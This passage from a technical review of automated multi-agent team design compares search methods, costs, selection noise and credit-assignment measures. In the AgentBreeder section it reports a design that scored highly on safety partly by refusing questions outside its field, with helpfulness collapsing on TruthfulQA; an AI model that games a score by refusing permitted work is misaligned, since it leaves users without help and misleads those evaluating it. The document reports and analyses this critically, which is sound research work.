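Their main measure, cosine similarity, has a bias that they acknowledge. If two designs each answer a share $p$ of the questions correctly and their successes are independent, their expected similarity is about $p$. Two unrelated designs that are right 80% of the time therefore look more alike than two that are right 40% of the time. This bias may explain some of the apparent variety under the cumulative rule, where many designs were weak. It matters less when comparing the other two rules, whose designs had similar scores. A second measure, which counts disagreements, gave similar trends.

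El and colleagues also counted the questions that at least one of the 90 designs from the three searches answered correctly. Averaged over the four tasks, this coverage was 95.9% under the parallel rule and 94.4% under the evolutionary rule. Coverage means little on the two multiple-choice tasks, because 90 designs guessing at random would almost certainly cover every question. On mathematics and reading, where lucky guesses are rarer, coverage was about two points lower under the evolutionary rule than under the parallel rule.

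This variety is between whole teams, so a population of similar teams could still have specialized members within each team. But when teams are similar, there is less to gain from recombining their parts or from sending each question to the team most likely to solve it.

### When a search pays for itself

The search itself costs money, and the winning team is often expensive to use. A run of Meta Agent Search cost Hu and colleagues about $300 to $500, mostly for testing candidate teams. El and colleagues found that the designs from all three rules cost more per question on average than the hand-made ones, and that the cumulative rule produced the most expensive designs.

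They judged the investment by the cost of a correct answer. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, $c_d$ the designed team's cost per question and $a_d$ its accuracy, and let $c_h$ and $a_h$ be the same quantities for the best hand-made design. After $n$ questions, the designed team has cost $(C_0 + n c_d)/(n a_d)$ per correct answer, and the hand-made design $c_h/a_h$. The two are equal at

$$n^* = \frac{C_0}{a_d\,c_h/a_h - c_d}$$

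Suppose a hand-made design is right 60% of the time at 1.2 cents per question, and a $40 search finds a team that is right 72% of the time at 1.24 cents. The denominator is 0.2 cents, so the search pays for itself after 20,000 questions. If the new team cost 1.5 cents per question, the denominator would be negative, and no amount of use would recover the $40.

El and colleagues found that the parallel rule broke even at about 15,000 questions on reading comprehension and on general knowledge. They found no break-even point for that rule on the other two tasks, or for the other two rules on any task. Even the large gain in mathematics did not make up for the extra cost per question.

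This standard suits tasks where correct answers are easy to recognize and equally valuable. When mistakes have serious consequences, a user might reasonably pay more per correct answer to get fewer wrong ones. The prices are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but cheaper models would lower the cost of both searching for a system and using it, so the break-even point might not move much. It would move if a better designer model found larger gains or cheaper teams.

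### Drawing teams from a grammar

If a designer model gains little from its archive, one can ask how much the model itself contributes. Instead of using a designer model, Singh and colleagues split four hand-made designs into reusable components, wrote rules for how the components may follow one another, and drew teams at random from those rules.

The rules form a context-free grammar, a set of instructions for replacing a symbol with other symbols until only concrete components remain. Each component accepts one answer or several and passes on one or several. One rule lets a team begin with a component that produces several answers if the next component accepts several. Five parallel solvers followed by a majority vote is a familiar design, and so is the same team with two rounds of debate before the vote. A critic can't come first because it needs an answer to criticize. Every team the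 grammar produces therefore runs, and each component receives the output of the one before, which rules out the kind of fault that discarded the ARC experts' comments.

The search draws 30 teams, scores each on 160 validation questions and keeps the best. One refinement ensures that the search also tries rare components. Unlike a designer model, the search does not use the scores to propose the next team.

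| Average over five tests | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made debate | 53.6 | 66.4 |
| AFlow | 52.5 | 66.3 |
| Meta Agent Search | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| Grammar Search | 55.0 | 68.1 |

Leads of about one point are too small to show that the grammar is better. Singh and colleagues tested each winning team many times, but the spread they report covers only variation between those tests, not variation between repeated runs of the whole search. It is more surprising that random draws kept up at all. Thompson sampling and tree search, which use earlier scores to choose the next team, brought no improvement within this grammar.

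The timing of the best designs fits what El and colleagues found. If 30 designs were drawn independently, each equally likely to be the best, the best would appear around the middle of the search on average. The best design actually appeared at iteration 11.5 on average in Grammar Search and at iteration 3 in Meta Agent Search. Later designs in Meta Agent Search were mostly no better, although their code grew by an average of 524 characters per iteration. These averages come from few searches, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from trying several designs and keeping the best.

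Grammar Search costs about as much per attempt as Meta Agent Search, which weakens the argument for it on cost. In Singh and colleagues' tests, Grammar Search was 18% cheaper counting only working designs, at $8.37 per design against $10.25. But 23% of the designs from Meta Agent Search crashed or scored zero, and a failed design cost only $1.21 because the program soon stopped work on it. At these prices, 30 attempts cost about $245 with Meta Agent Search and $251 with Grammar Search. The advantage of Grammar Search is that all 30 attempts yield a usable team.

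The restriction also means that prompts are fixed, so the search can't write a new instruction for one member to suit what the others do. It can combine solvers, critics and voters, but the people who write the components must design any other division of labour. *EvoMAS* searches over structured specifications rather than free-form code, but it can change the prompts in them.

### Learning from the designs that a search discards

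A search usually tests dozens of teams but reports only one. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead kept all the working teams from 1,701 AFlow searches, 28,568 in total. The searches covered 26 kinds of logic puzzle, including Sudoku and magic squares. GPT-5.4 designed the teams, and its smaller versions, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, ran them. A program checked every answer, so no judge model could distort the scores.

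The designer model built its teams from six operators. In the parallel operator, several solvers work in isolation and another member combines their answers. In another, members take turns reading and adding to a shared document. The other four are a chain of single calls, a debate, and versions of the parallel and debate operators with a coordinator or moderator. About 3% of the designs failed to run, compared with the 23% that Singh and colleagues saw in Meta Agent Search. The newer designer model and the fixed operators may both have contributed to the lower failure rate.

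To find out which features go with high scores, Cadet and colleagues had another language model propose features that a program could read from the code and prompts. They kept the features that helped predict scores, which run from 0 to 1, and then used searches they had set aside to compare teams with and without each feature. Because teams from the same search are related, they never split a search when dividing the data. They limited the comparison to 13 puzzles on which the features predicted scores well enough.

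| Feature of the team | Median difference, first set of searches | Median difference, held-out searches | Held-out puzzles with a clear effect in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with isolated parallel solvers | −0.036 | −0.045 | 4 of 12 |
| Uses a shared document | +0.072 | +0.135 | 6 of 10 |
| Has longer prompts than the median | +0.073 | +0.118 | 6 of 13 |
| Has more placeholders than the median | +0.102 | +0.059 | 7 of 13 |

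A placeholder is a slot in a prompt that the program fills with the question or with another member's output. Prompts mattered about as much as the choice of communication pattern, which is consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found for MASS.

The effect of using a shared document was stable on the ten puzzles that appear in both columns, with a median of about 0.138 in the first set of searches and 0.135 in the held-out set. The overall figure seems to double on the held-out searches because three puzzles had too few teams to be included. Cadet and colleagues present the effect as an advantage over debate, but they compare teams that use a shared document with all teams that don't. In the simpler comparison of average scores, teams with a shared document scored 0.23 and teams with a debate scored 0.18. The shared-document teams also cost nearly twice as much, $0.25 against $0.13, because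 every member has to read a growing document.

The result for parallel solvers does not necessarily contradict the success of MASS's nine solvers and a vote, because MASS compared voting with a single answer, while Cadet and colleagues compared parallel solvers with other kinds of team. They also ran every member at temperature zero, so their parallel solvers could differ only through their prompts and were more likely to share mistakes.

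These differences don't show that the features caused them, because the designer model chose which features to use. It may add a shared document late in a search, after it has improved the prompts, or start with parallel solvers by default. Difficulty can also distort the comparisons, since each one pools the easy, medium and hard versions of a puzzle. Suppose teams score 0.6 on the easy version and 0.1 on the hard one, whatever their design. If 60% of the teams with a shared document and 40% of those without one worked on the easy version, and the rest worked on the hard one, the first group would average 0.40 and the second 0.30, even though the shared document had no effect.

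Held-out searches guard against patterns that arose by chance in one set of searches, but they don't remove this problem, because the same designer model produced both sets and its tendencies will recur. Cadet and colleagues describe their estimates as observational and do not claim that longer prompts cause higher scores. To test the shared document itself, an experimenter would have to replace it with a debate in a random half of a set of existing teams, then rerun all the teams with the same models and budget.

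## Breeding teams by mutation and recombination

EvoMAS and GRAFT each have a step that makes a child from two parents, while Meta Agent Search and AFlow build on earlier designs without one. Both EvoMAS and GRAFT use terms from genetics, and the comparison fits well except in one respect, which affects what happens to the team members.

### How far the biology carries over

In the comparison with biology, a team's written design corresponds to a genome, the running team to an organism, and the team's score to the organism's fitness. Members resemble genes. The program normally copies them together, so a useless member can spread with a useful one, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Recombination can separate the two, because a child team may take one member from each parent and test each with a new teammate.

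These systems differ from biological evolution in where variation comes from. Biological mutation is blind, meaning a mutation is no more likely to occur because the organism needs it. Random edits to a prompt would mostly produce gibberish. *Evolving Excellence* (Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues, 2025), which tunes the settings of existing agents, gives this as a reason for having a language model make the changes. The model can take into account what a verifier is for, and in EvoMAS it also receives a log of what went wrong. If the log shows that a solver made a mistake in a long sum, the model can instruct that solver to do the sum in code. Even before it is scored, a directed change like this is more likely to help than a random edit.

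Directed variation makes it harder to tell what selection contributes, since a capable model might improve a team just as much by revising it repeatedly without any competing teams. It also gives the search a second way to judge members. For example, a model that reads the log may detect that the verifier ignores the second solver and rewrite that solver's prompt. Changes to the members then depend on what the designer model finds in the log as well as on the score.

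### How EvoMAS works

Each design in EvoMAS is a text file that specifies the parts of a team listed in the earlier definition. A fixed program reads the file and runs the team, so the designer model never writes control code. On every benchmark, at least 96.8% of the teams ran without a structural failure.

The fixed program seems to follow the message routes less strictly than the definition requires. In the software that Hu and colleagues describe, each member receives the outputs of all members that have already run, not just those with arrows pointing to it. If so, removing an arrow changes what a member reads only when it also changes the order in which members run.

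Meta Agent Search looks for one team that does well on a whole set of questions. EvoMAS evolves a team for each question as it arrives, and a design's score is its result on that question alone. The designer model carries out four operators:

- *Select* picks a few starting designs from the archive, using notes on the tasks that each has handled, and adapts them to the question.
- *Mutate* changes one design. The designer model reads the log, names the most damaging fault and changes exactly one type of component: prompts, models, tools or topology. It may change that component in several members at once, for instance by rewriting every prompt.
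- *Crossover* combines two designs. The child takes its whole topology from one parent. For each position in it, the designer model takes the member from either parent or mixes the two, perhaps giving one parent's prompt to the other's model.
- *Consolidate* writes a short summary of which changes helped. On later questions, the designer model sees up to three summaries from similar tasks.

The program chooses mutation with probability 0.8 and crossover with probability 0.2. Mutation applies to the best design so far, and crossover to the best two. If the designer model writes an invalid file, the program uses a parent design instead.

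After each run, a judge model scores the result from 0 to 100, and the program subtracts the penalty for tokens and time described earlier. The penalty is $\beta$, one millionth by default, times the combined measure of tokens and time. That measure ranges from about 100,000 to 32 million, so the penalty ranges from about 0.1 to 32 points. An extra member therefore adds very little to the penalty on a short puzzle, but on a long programming task the penalty can decide which team wins.

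### One question worked through

Suppose the question is a long arithmetic problem, and *Select* picks two designs. Design A is the team of two solvers and a verifier, and Design B is a chain of a solver, a critic and a reviser. The marks and costs below are invented, but the rules come from EvoMAS.

| Design | How it arose | Judge's mark | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | selected | 60 | 300,000 | 59.7 |
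| B | selected | 50 | 400,000 | 49.6 |
| A1 | mutation of A | 80 | 500,000 | 79.5 |
| A2 | mutation of A1 | 80 | 900,000 | 79.1 |

The first draw is a mutation. The log of A shows both solvers making arithmetic errors when they work without code, so the designer model changes the prompts to tell the solvers to compute in code and the verifier to rerun that code. The second draw is also a mutation, in which the designer model switches the verifier to a slower model that writes more. The score stays the same, so the cost penalty puts A2 behind A1.

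The third draw is a crossover of the two best designs, A1 and A2. They are parent and child, with the same topology and prompts, and differ only in the verifier's model, so crossover has almost nothing to combine. B's critic is never tried in A's team. A1 then runs once more to produce the answer. It enters the archive with a second solver that may have added nothing, and *Consolidate* records that computing in code fixed the slips.

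This kind of inbreeding follows from the rules. Each successful mutation produces a new best design and leaves its parent as a likely second best. Crossover between unrelated designs happens mainly when mutation has failed to beat the runner-up. Crossover of any kind is also infrequent. With three steps per question, the chance of at least one crossover is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. Hu and colleagues report no test of EvoMAS without crossover, so crossover's contribution is unknown. They say the designer model prefers mutation at first and crossover once designs have specialized, but this is hard to reconcile with a random draw.

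The paper's account of team size is also inconsistent. The mutation prompt forbids adding or removing members, and a child inherits all its positions from one parent, so neither mutation nor recombination should change the number of members. Yet the paper's examples include teams that shrink to a few members and acquire new roles. These changes may come from *Select*, which adapts a design before evolution on a given question begins.

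### EvoMAS's results

Hu and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet as the designer model and three models for the team members, all from 2024 or 2025. BBEH contains 23 kinds of hard reasoning task, WorkBench tests office work with tools such as a calendar, and SWE-bench Verified requires fixing real bugs in open-source software. The main evolutionary baseline was EvoAgent.

| Members' model | BBEH: EvoAgent | BBEH: EvoMAS | WorkBench: EvoAgent | WorkBench: EvoMAS | SWE-bench: EvoAgent | SWE-bench: EvoMAS |
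|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.2 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 44.5 | 36.1 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.5 | 52.8 | 36.2 | 39.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.7 | 43.0 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 53.3 | 60.4 |
| Chosen for each member | – | 58.7 | – | 48.9 | – | 63.8 |

EvoMAS won every comparison in the table except BBEH with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where EvoAgent was 3.7 points ahead. The paper's headline 10.5-point lead on BBEH (58.7 against 48.2) is for teams that could use three models over teams that could use only one. When both used the same model, the difference ranged from −3.7 to +9.3 points.

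Letting EvoMAS choose a model for each team member did not always improve results. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software faults, it scored 52.9% with that choice and 57.6% when every member had to use Qwen3-Coder-480B. The larger search space included the all-Qwen team, so the search failed to settle on a better available option.

EvoMAS's performance depends a lot on the designer model. On SWE-bench Verified, with the same models available for the team members, it scored 56.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as designer, 63.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 67.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Hu and colleagues stress that even the lowest score beats the 50.2% baseline of a single agent on Qwen3-235B. But a single agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which the teams could also use, matched that lowest score.

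The designer reads each question before it writes the prompts, so a designer stronger than the team members may help partly by putting hints in the prompts. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as both designer and members, which removes that difference in ability, EvoMAS solved 79.1% of SWE-bench Verified, against 70.4% for a single agent. The team used more than ten times as many tokens as the single agent, but EvoMAS also did better in budget-matched tests run by Hu and colleagues.

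### What the gains depend on

The ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) used BBEH-Mini, a sample of 460 BBEH questions, and the team members ran on Qwen3-235B.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.6 |
| Best seed design, no evolution | 42.9 |
| EvoMAS, no seed designs, five steps | 33.5 |
| EvoMAS, nothing carried over between questions | 40.4 |
| EvoMAS, only new designs carried over | 42.6 |
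| EvoMAS, only summaries carried over | 43.7 |
| Full EvoMAS, three steps | 49.1 |

The seeds were three hand-made designs: a majority vote, a debate and a peer review. Without them, accuracy dropped by 15.6 points, to below that of a single agent. Seeds can also be written by an agent, and five such designs led to 47.4% accuracy. Adding a 14-member design called Croto to the usual three seeds reduced accuracy to 44.1%.

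Hu and colleagues conclude that evolution on a single question is enough to beat hand-made teams, based on the run in which nothing carried over between questions. They compared that run with a hand-made peer-review team that scored 39.8%, but elsewhere they report 42.9% for the best seed. The results are therefore not evidence that three steps on one question improve on the best seed. Scores rise when designs or summaries pass from one question to the next. Passing on both adds 8.7 points, more than the sum of the two separate gains (5.5 points).

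El and colleagues, by contrast, found that Meta Agent Search did worse when its designer model saw all its earlier designs. EvoMAS shows the designer model a few relevant records instead of the entire history, which may be why its records help. These records also let EvoMAS learn from earlier questions in the benchmark, while most of its rivals started afresh on each question. The exception was EvoAgent, which could also carry its population forward.

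Of the depths tested, three steps gave the highest score on both benchmarks. BBEH-Mini accuracy was 45.2% after one step, 49.1% after three and 47.6% after five, and the WorkBench scores were 46.2%, 48.9% and 48.3%. With 460 questions, the sampling error on each BBEH-Mini score is about two points, so the drop from three steps to five could be chance. It could also be real, because each further step gives the judge another opportunity to overrate a bad answer.

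Replacing the judge with true answers removed its mistakes and raised accuracy by 3.4 points on BBEH-Mini, 1.5 on WorkBench and 3.1 on SWE-bench. Even then, EvoMAS reached only 47.8% on BBEH-Mini. When true answers pick the winner, the search fails only if no candidate solves the question or if the winner gets it wrong when it runs again. Most failures therefore came from a lack of good candidate teams, which better selection alone could not have fixed.

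### Varying single agents: EvoAgent

*EVOAGENT* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same biological terms to single agents. The program copies individual agents' settings, such as role, skills and prompt. It starts with one agent and builds a team around it for a given request.

Given a request for a three-day trip with a pet, the initial agent writes a plan. In the step that Yuan and colleagues call crossover, a language model reads this plan, identifies which skills need improvement and updates the agent's settings. This step uses only one parent and its output, so it is closer to a directed mutation in the usual sense of the term. In the mutation step, the model makes the new agents differ from their parents, producing, for example, one agent for accommodation and one for transport. A quality check discards a hotel agent because it duplicates the accommodation agent. The remaining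 agents each write a plan, and the model merges these with the initial agent's plan.

EvoAgent does not score the team during this process. Its quality check tests whether an agent has inherited its parent's characteristics and is different enough from it, but not whether the agent improves the plan. EvoAgent therefore selects for agents that look different without testing whether the variety is useful, and the final merge can hide the fact that an agent contributed nothing.

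The most informative control is Self-Refine, in which one agent criticizes and revises its own answer. Both methods ran for three rounds, and EvoAgent added one new agent in each. With GPT-4, EvoAgent solved 77.0% of 200 logic puzzles and Self-Refine solved 64.5%. EvoAgent also led by 9.8 points on a writing task that required trivia answers and by 5.2 on a word-guessing game. New agents helped more than further revision by the same agent, though the two methods may have used different numbers of tokens. The gain was smaller on ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks. In the 2024 preprint of *EVOAGENT*, GPT-4 averaged 28.0 on ScienceWorld on its own and 30.4 with one evolved agent.

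These results come from models that are now old. The approach can still be competitive, since EvoAgent won on one benchmark in the newer comparison in EvoMAS, and that benchmark tests hard reasoning. EvoAgent does not search over message routes or choose models for its members, so it won using only varied agents and a merging step.

### Breeding programs: AgentBreeder

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) again searches over whole teams written as Python programs, which the paper calls scaffolds. The search starts with the same seven hand-made designs as Meta Agent Search and produces ten new programs per generation. Rosser and Foerster made mutation twice as likely as crossover because this sped up the search in trials.

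Of these methods, AgentBreeder comes closest to blind variation. For each mutation, it draws an instruction at random from a list that Rosser and Foerster wrote in advance. The instruction doesn't depend on how the team failed, although a language model still determines how to carry it out. Crossover prompts the model to combine two programs in a way likely to improve performance. Rosser and Foerster treat each program as a black box and leave study of individual members' behaviour to future work.

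To stop one type of team from taking over, AgentBreeder sorts the programs into groups with similar names and code and picks parents from the best in each group. When it optimizes both ability and safety, the best programs are those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other program in the group beats them on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose three programs score 70, 60 and 55 for ability and 50, 80 and 60 for safety. Only the first two are on the front, because the second beats the third on both measures.

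With GPT-4o mini running the teams, the gains in ability were modest. The best evolved design scored 79.0 on a reading test, against 78.0 for the best seed. It scored 85.2% against 81.6% on general knowledge, and 39.2% against 32.4% on graduate-level science. The margins of error were around four to six points. Rosser and Foerster observed that the gain over the seeds shrank when they used better models than those in the original Meta Agent Search experiments.

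The safety scores rose much more, but one design got 95.2% partly by replying that it couldn't help with questions outside its field. On TruthfulQA, which Rosser and Foerster used to measure helpfulness, this design scored 49.6%, while the seeds scored at least 85%. Selection by team score favours whatever raises the score, and here a team could raise it by refusing to answer.

In their main ablation, Rosser and Foerster dropped the safety objective and selected teams for ability alone. They conclude that selecting for both safety and ability also produced more able teams, perhaps because the second measure gave a clearer signal. The reading test supports this, since teams selected for both scored 79.0 and those selected for ability alone scored 72.3. But on graduate-level science, the teams selected for ability alone did better, scoring 41.2% compared with 39.2%.

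### Showing crossover how the parents failed: GRAFT

GRAFT also copies whole Python programs. Ebrahimi and colleagues show the designer model up to three successful and six failed runs for each parent, without the correct answers. These runs come from earlier scoring, so they need no extra tests. The designer model then combines the parents and adds something new in the same step, so GRAFT has no separate mutation operator.

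To choose a parent, GRAFT draws three of the five designs in the population and takes the one with the highest score. If the three are always different designs and there are no ties, the two lowest-scoring designs can never become parents, because every draw includes at least one better design.

The central ablation removes the sample runs and leaves the code, scores, instructions and budget unchanged. Qwen3.5-35B is both the designer and the members' model. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, accuracy was 56.7% without the runs and 91.6% with them. On ARC's visual puzzles, it was 56.7% without them and 58.0% with them, a difference well within the sampling error on 200 puzzles.

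The MGSM result reflects answer formats more than teamwork. The hand-made seeds scored between 2.6% and 12.5% on these easy problems, seemingly largely because the scoring program rejected the form of their answers. Repeated error messages exposed the fault, and successful children converted the answers. AFlow reached 92.0% on MGSM without GRAFT's method. The ablation also compares only one winning design under each condition, and the repeated searches by El and colleagues showed how much luck can affect such a comparison. The ablation is still the most direct test of execution evidence among these methods, but it doesn't compare directed with blind variation, because a language model wrote the children in both conditions.

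A run on CRUXEval-I shows how the evidence guides the search. In this task, a team gets a Python function and an output and must find an input that produces it. The seed teams often found the right values but bundled them into a single argument, so the function crashed. Three to five of the six failed runs shown for each seed had this fault. In generation 5, the designer model added an agent to report how many arguments the function takes. In generation 6 it required a single expression as the final answer, and in generation 10 it added code to unpack the arguments. These three designs had validation accuracies of 53.9%, 59.4% and 68.8%. The winning team, from generation 12, scored 68.0% on the test questions, compared with 41.5% for the best hand-made design and 64.1% for AFlow.

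Over six test settings, GRAFT averaged 82.0% and the strongest rival, SwarmAgentic, averaged 72.2%. Most of this gap comes from one set of hard calculation questions, on which GRAFT led by 43 points. Over the other five settings, GRAFT led by an average of 3.3 points. The ranking depended on which model designed the teams. In a separate CRUXEval-I test with Qwen3.5-9B as the model for the team members, SwarmAgentic beat GRAFT by 62.0% to 53.9% when Qwen3.5-35B designed the teams, but GRAFT won by 60.2% to 46.4% when gpt-oss-120b designed them.

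The runs that GRAFT shows its designer model contain the team's response, whether it was right, and any error message. They show how the team failed as a whole, which is enough to repair a badly formatted answer. But they leave out the messages between members, so the designer model has no direct evidence of which member caused the failure or whether the verifier used the second solver's work.

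## What the team's score shows about a single member

A search can estimate a member's contribution without reading the team's messages, by comparing the team's scores with and without that member. If adding a critic raises the score from 50% to 52%, the gain may be due to the critic, but chance alone often produces a difference of that size. Even an exact measurement would describe the critic's effect only in that particular team.

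### Telling a useful member from a lucky one

Suppose the critic really is worth two points, and the program tests each team on its own 100 questions. At about 50% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

The true difference is less than a third of that. The team with the critic therefore ranks higher only about 61% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If ties go to the older design, as in GRAFT, a new design that is two points better wins only about 58% of the time.

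More questions help, but slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of their number. It also helps to give both teams the same questions. A hard question then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out. For $n$ shared questions, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\sigma_{AB}}{n}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two teams' results on a single question. The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is large when the teams tend to succeed on the same questions. With separate questions it drops out, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction from sharing questions "free".

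The table shows how often the better team ranks higher. The last column assumes the teams disagree on 20% of the questions, with only the better team right on 11% and only the other team on 9%.

| Questions per team | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 67% |
| 400 | 71% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 92% |

To rank the teams correctly 95% of the time, the program would need about 3,400 questions per team if each team answers different questions, and 1,350 if the teams all answer the same ones.

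A model's score depends partly on which questions were chosen, even if the model always gives the same answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes this noise from the variation in a model's answers to the same question. When two models are tested on the same questions, the variation in answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so running each model several times and averaging the results makes the comparison more precise. AFlow does this with five runs per design. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models is about 6 points if they get different questions and 4 if they get the same ones. Averaging over repeated answers to the same questions reduces it to 1 or 2.

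Scores are also noisy for systems that act over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and some variation remained at temperature zero. With a single run per task, it is easy to miss that a member adds two points to the team's score.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, checked how often a search would correctly rank two candidates with similar scores. They took 24 searches in which every candidate had answered all 300 questions, and replayed them as if the program had seen only 60 answers from most candidates. Among pairs whose full scores differed by at most three points, the program ranked 62.6% correctly when each candidate had its own 60 random questions. Giving candidates the same random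 questions raised this to 64.9%. Giving them the same questions, chosen because some early candidates had solved them and others had failed, raised it to 73.2%.

Repeated selection can make up for weak evidence in any one round. If a useful member has a 61% chance of winning each of 25 independent comparisons, it wins the majority about 87% of the time. But the comparisons must use fresh questions. If the program keeps reusing the same 100 questions, a member that happens to do well on them has the same advantage every time.

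After a search, Luo and colleagues choose the winner in rounds. They test all candidates on 30 questions and keep the best 30, then narrow these to 15, 8 and one as the number of questions grows to 60, 120 and 300. Most of the testing therefore goes to the strongest candidates. In one of their two search programs, this selection stage raised the average test score by 1.7 points, but scores from repeated searches on the same benchmark typically varied by about that much or more.

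Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe what selection under noise achieves with the breeder's equation from genetics:

$$R = h^2 S, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

$S$ is the selected candidate's measured lead over the average of its generation, and $R$ is its expected true lead. The fraction $h^2$ depends on how much the candidates truly differ (standard deviation $s$) and on the noise in their scores ($e$). If $s$ is 2 points and $e$ is 5, $h^2$ is about 0.14, so a design that scores 10 points above its generation's average is truly better by only 1.4 points on average.

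In the paper's main experiment, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher. With 16 selection questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on unseen ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The experiment improved instructions for a single model, but searches over teams also keep versions that score higher. Testing the starting and final instructions on 64 unseen questions removed the bias on average, but the estimated gain was still typically off by about 6 points. A test of that size can correct an inflated score but is too imprecise to detect a team member that adds two points.

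### Removal and the Shapley value

Suppose now that the scores are exact. Let $N$ be the full team and $v(S)$ the score when only the members in $S$ take part. Leave-one-out removal credits member $i$ with the loss that its absence causes:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, also considers smaller teams. Imagine that the members join one at a time. Each newcomer changes the score by some amount, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

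$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ have joined before $i$.

Take a team of two identical solvers and a verifier that can check a solution but can't write one. Either solver alone scores 0.6, and a solver with the verifier scores 0.8. The verifier alone scores 0, and a second solver never adds anything. There are six possible orders:

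| Order of joining | Solver 1 adds | Solver 2 adds | Verifier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1, solver 2, verifier | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Solver 1, verifier, solver 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Solver 2, solver 1, verifier | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Solver 2, verifier, solver 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Verifier, solver 1, solver 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier, solver 2, solver 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **0.333** | **0.333** | **0.133** |
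| **Leave-one-out removal** | **0** | **0** | **0.2** |

Each solver has a removal value of zero, although the team would score nothing if both were removed. With a cost penalty like that of EvoMAS, their removal values would be slightly negative. A program that deleted every member with a removal value of zero would leave only the verifier, with nothing to check. To avoid this, it would have to delete one member at a time and recalculate after each deletion.

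The Shapley values add up to the team's score of 0.8 and give the two identical solvers equal credit, but they don't show that one of the solvers is redundant. Each solver gets 0.333 and the verifier gets only 0.133, even though the verifier is the only member whose removal would lower the team's score.

The verifier's Shapley value also depends on how many copies of the solver are present. It is 0.1 with one solver, 0.133 with two and 0.15 with three. The verifier does the same job each time, but with more solvers it joins after at least one of them in a larger share of the possible orderings. If a search compares Shapley values across teams, the verifier could appear to have improved when only the number of solvers has changed.

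The copied solver here gets substantial credit under Shapley values. It adds nothing when it joins after the other copy, but it gets the full 0.6 or 0.8 in the half of the orders where it joins before it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), which proposes Shapley values as training signals, argues that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating another's work, but that isn't true in this case.

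An idle member, which adds nothing to any combination, gets zero on both measures. But a zero doesn't show that a member is idle, even for the Shapley value, because the contributions of a member that helps some combinations and harms others can average to zero.

Both measures also need a rule for what replaces an absent member. Yang, Mallick and colleagues suggest replaying the original run up to that member's first turn, substituting an empty message or a fixed reference model's output, and then having the remaining members write their later messages again. The same member can look valuable when replaced by an empty message but worthless when replaced by a competent general-purpose agent.

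Removing each member in turn takes one test of the full team plus one test per member, so 4 tests for three members and 11 for ten. Calculating an exact Shapley value requires testing every combination of members, which takes 7 tests for three members and 1,023 for ten. Training methods therefore approximate it. For example, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) credits each worker by masking only that worker in a finished run.

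Noise affects both measures. If each combination in the example team is tested on a separate set of 100 questions, a solver's removal value has a standard error of 5.7 points. Its Shapley value has a standard error of 2.8 points because it averages several differences, but it requires seven tests instead of four.

### Removing agents from a working system

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) studies a system that answers questions about public data, such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. One agent clarifies the question, one finds a dataset, one analyses the data in code and one writes the report, while an orchestrator coordinates them. The researchers removed each of the four agents in turn and had the orchestrator fill in for it. They did this with five models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 questions.

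A judge model then compared the full system's report with the reduced system's, without being told which was which. The table gives the share of comparisons that the full system won, counting each tie as half a win, so 50% means no difference.

| Agent removed | GPT OSS 120B: factual consistency | GPT OSS 120B: completeness | GPT-4o Mini: factual consistency | GPT-4o Mini: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
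| Analysis | 96% | 96% | 42% | 88% |
| Data discovery | 94% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| Report writing | 96% | 100% | 44% | 68% |
| Clarification | 98% | 98% | 63% | 74% |

With GPT OSS 120B, every agent seems to matter. With GPT-4o Mini, the analysis and report agents made the reports more complete but, if anything, slightly less consistent. The judge preferred the reports made without the analysis agent somewhat more often, so the 42% points away from Montazeri and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-4o Mini depends on that agent for its facts. With 50 questions, however, the standard error is about 7 points, so 42% and 44% are both compatible with no effect.

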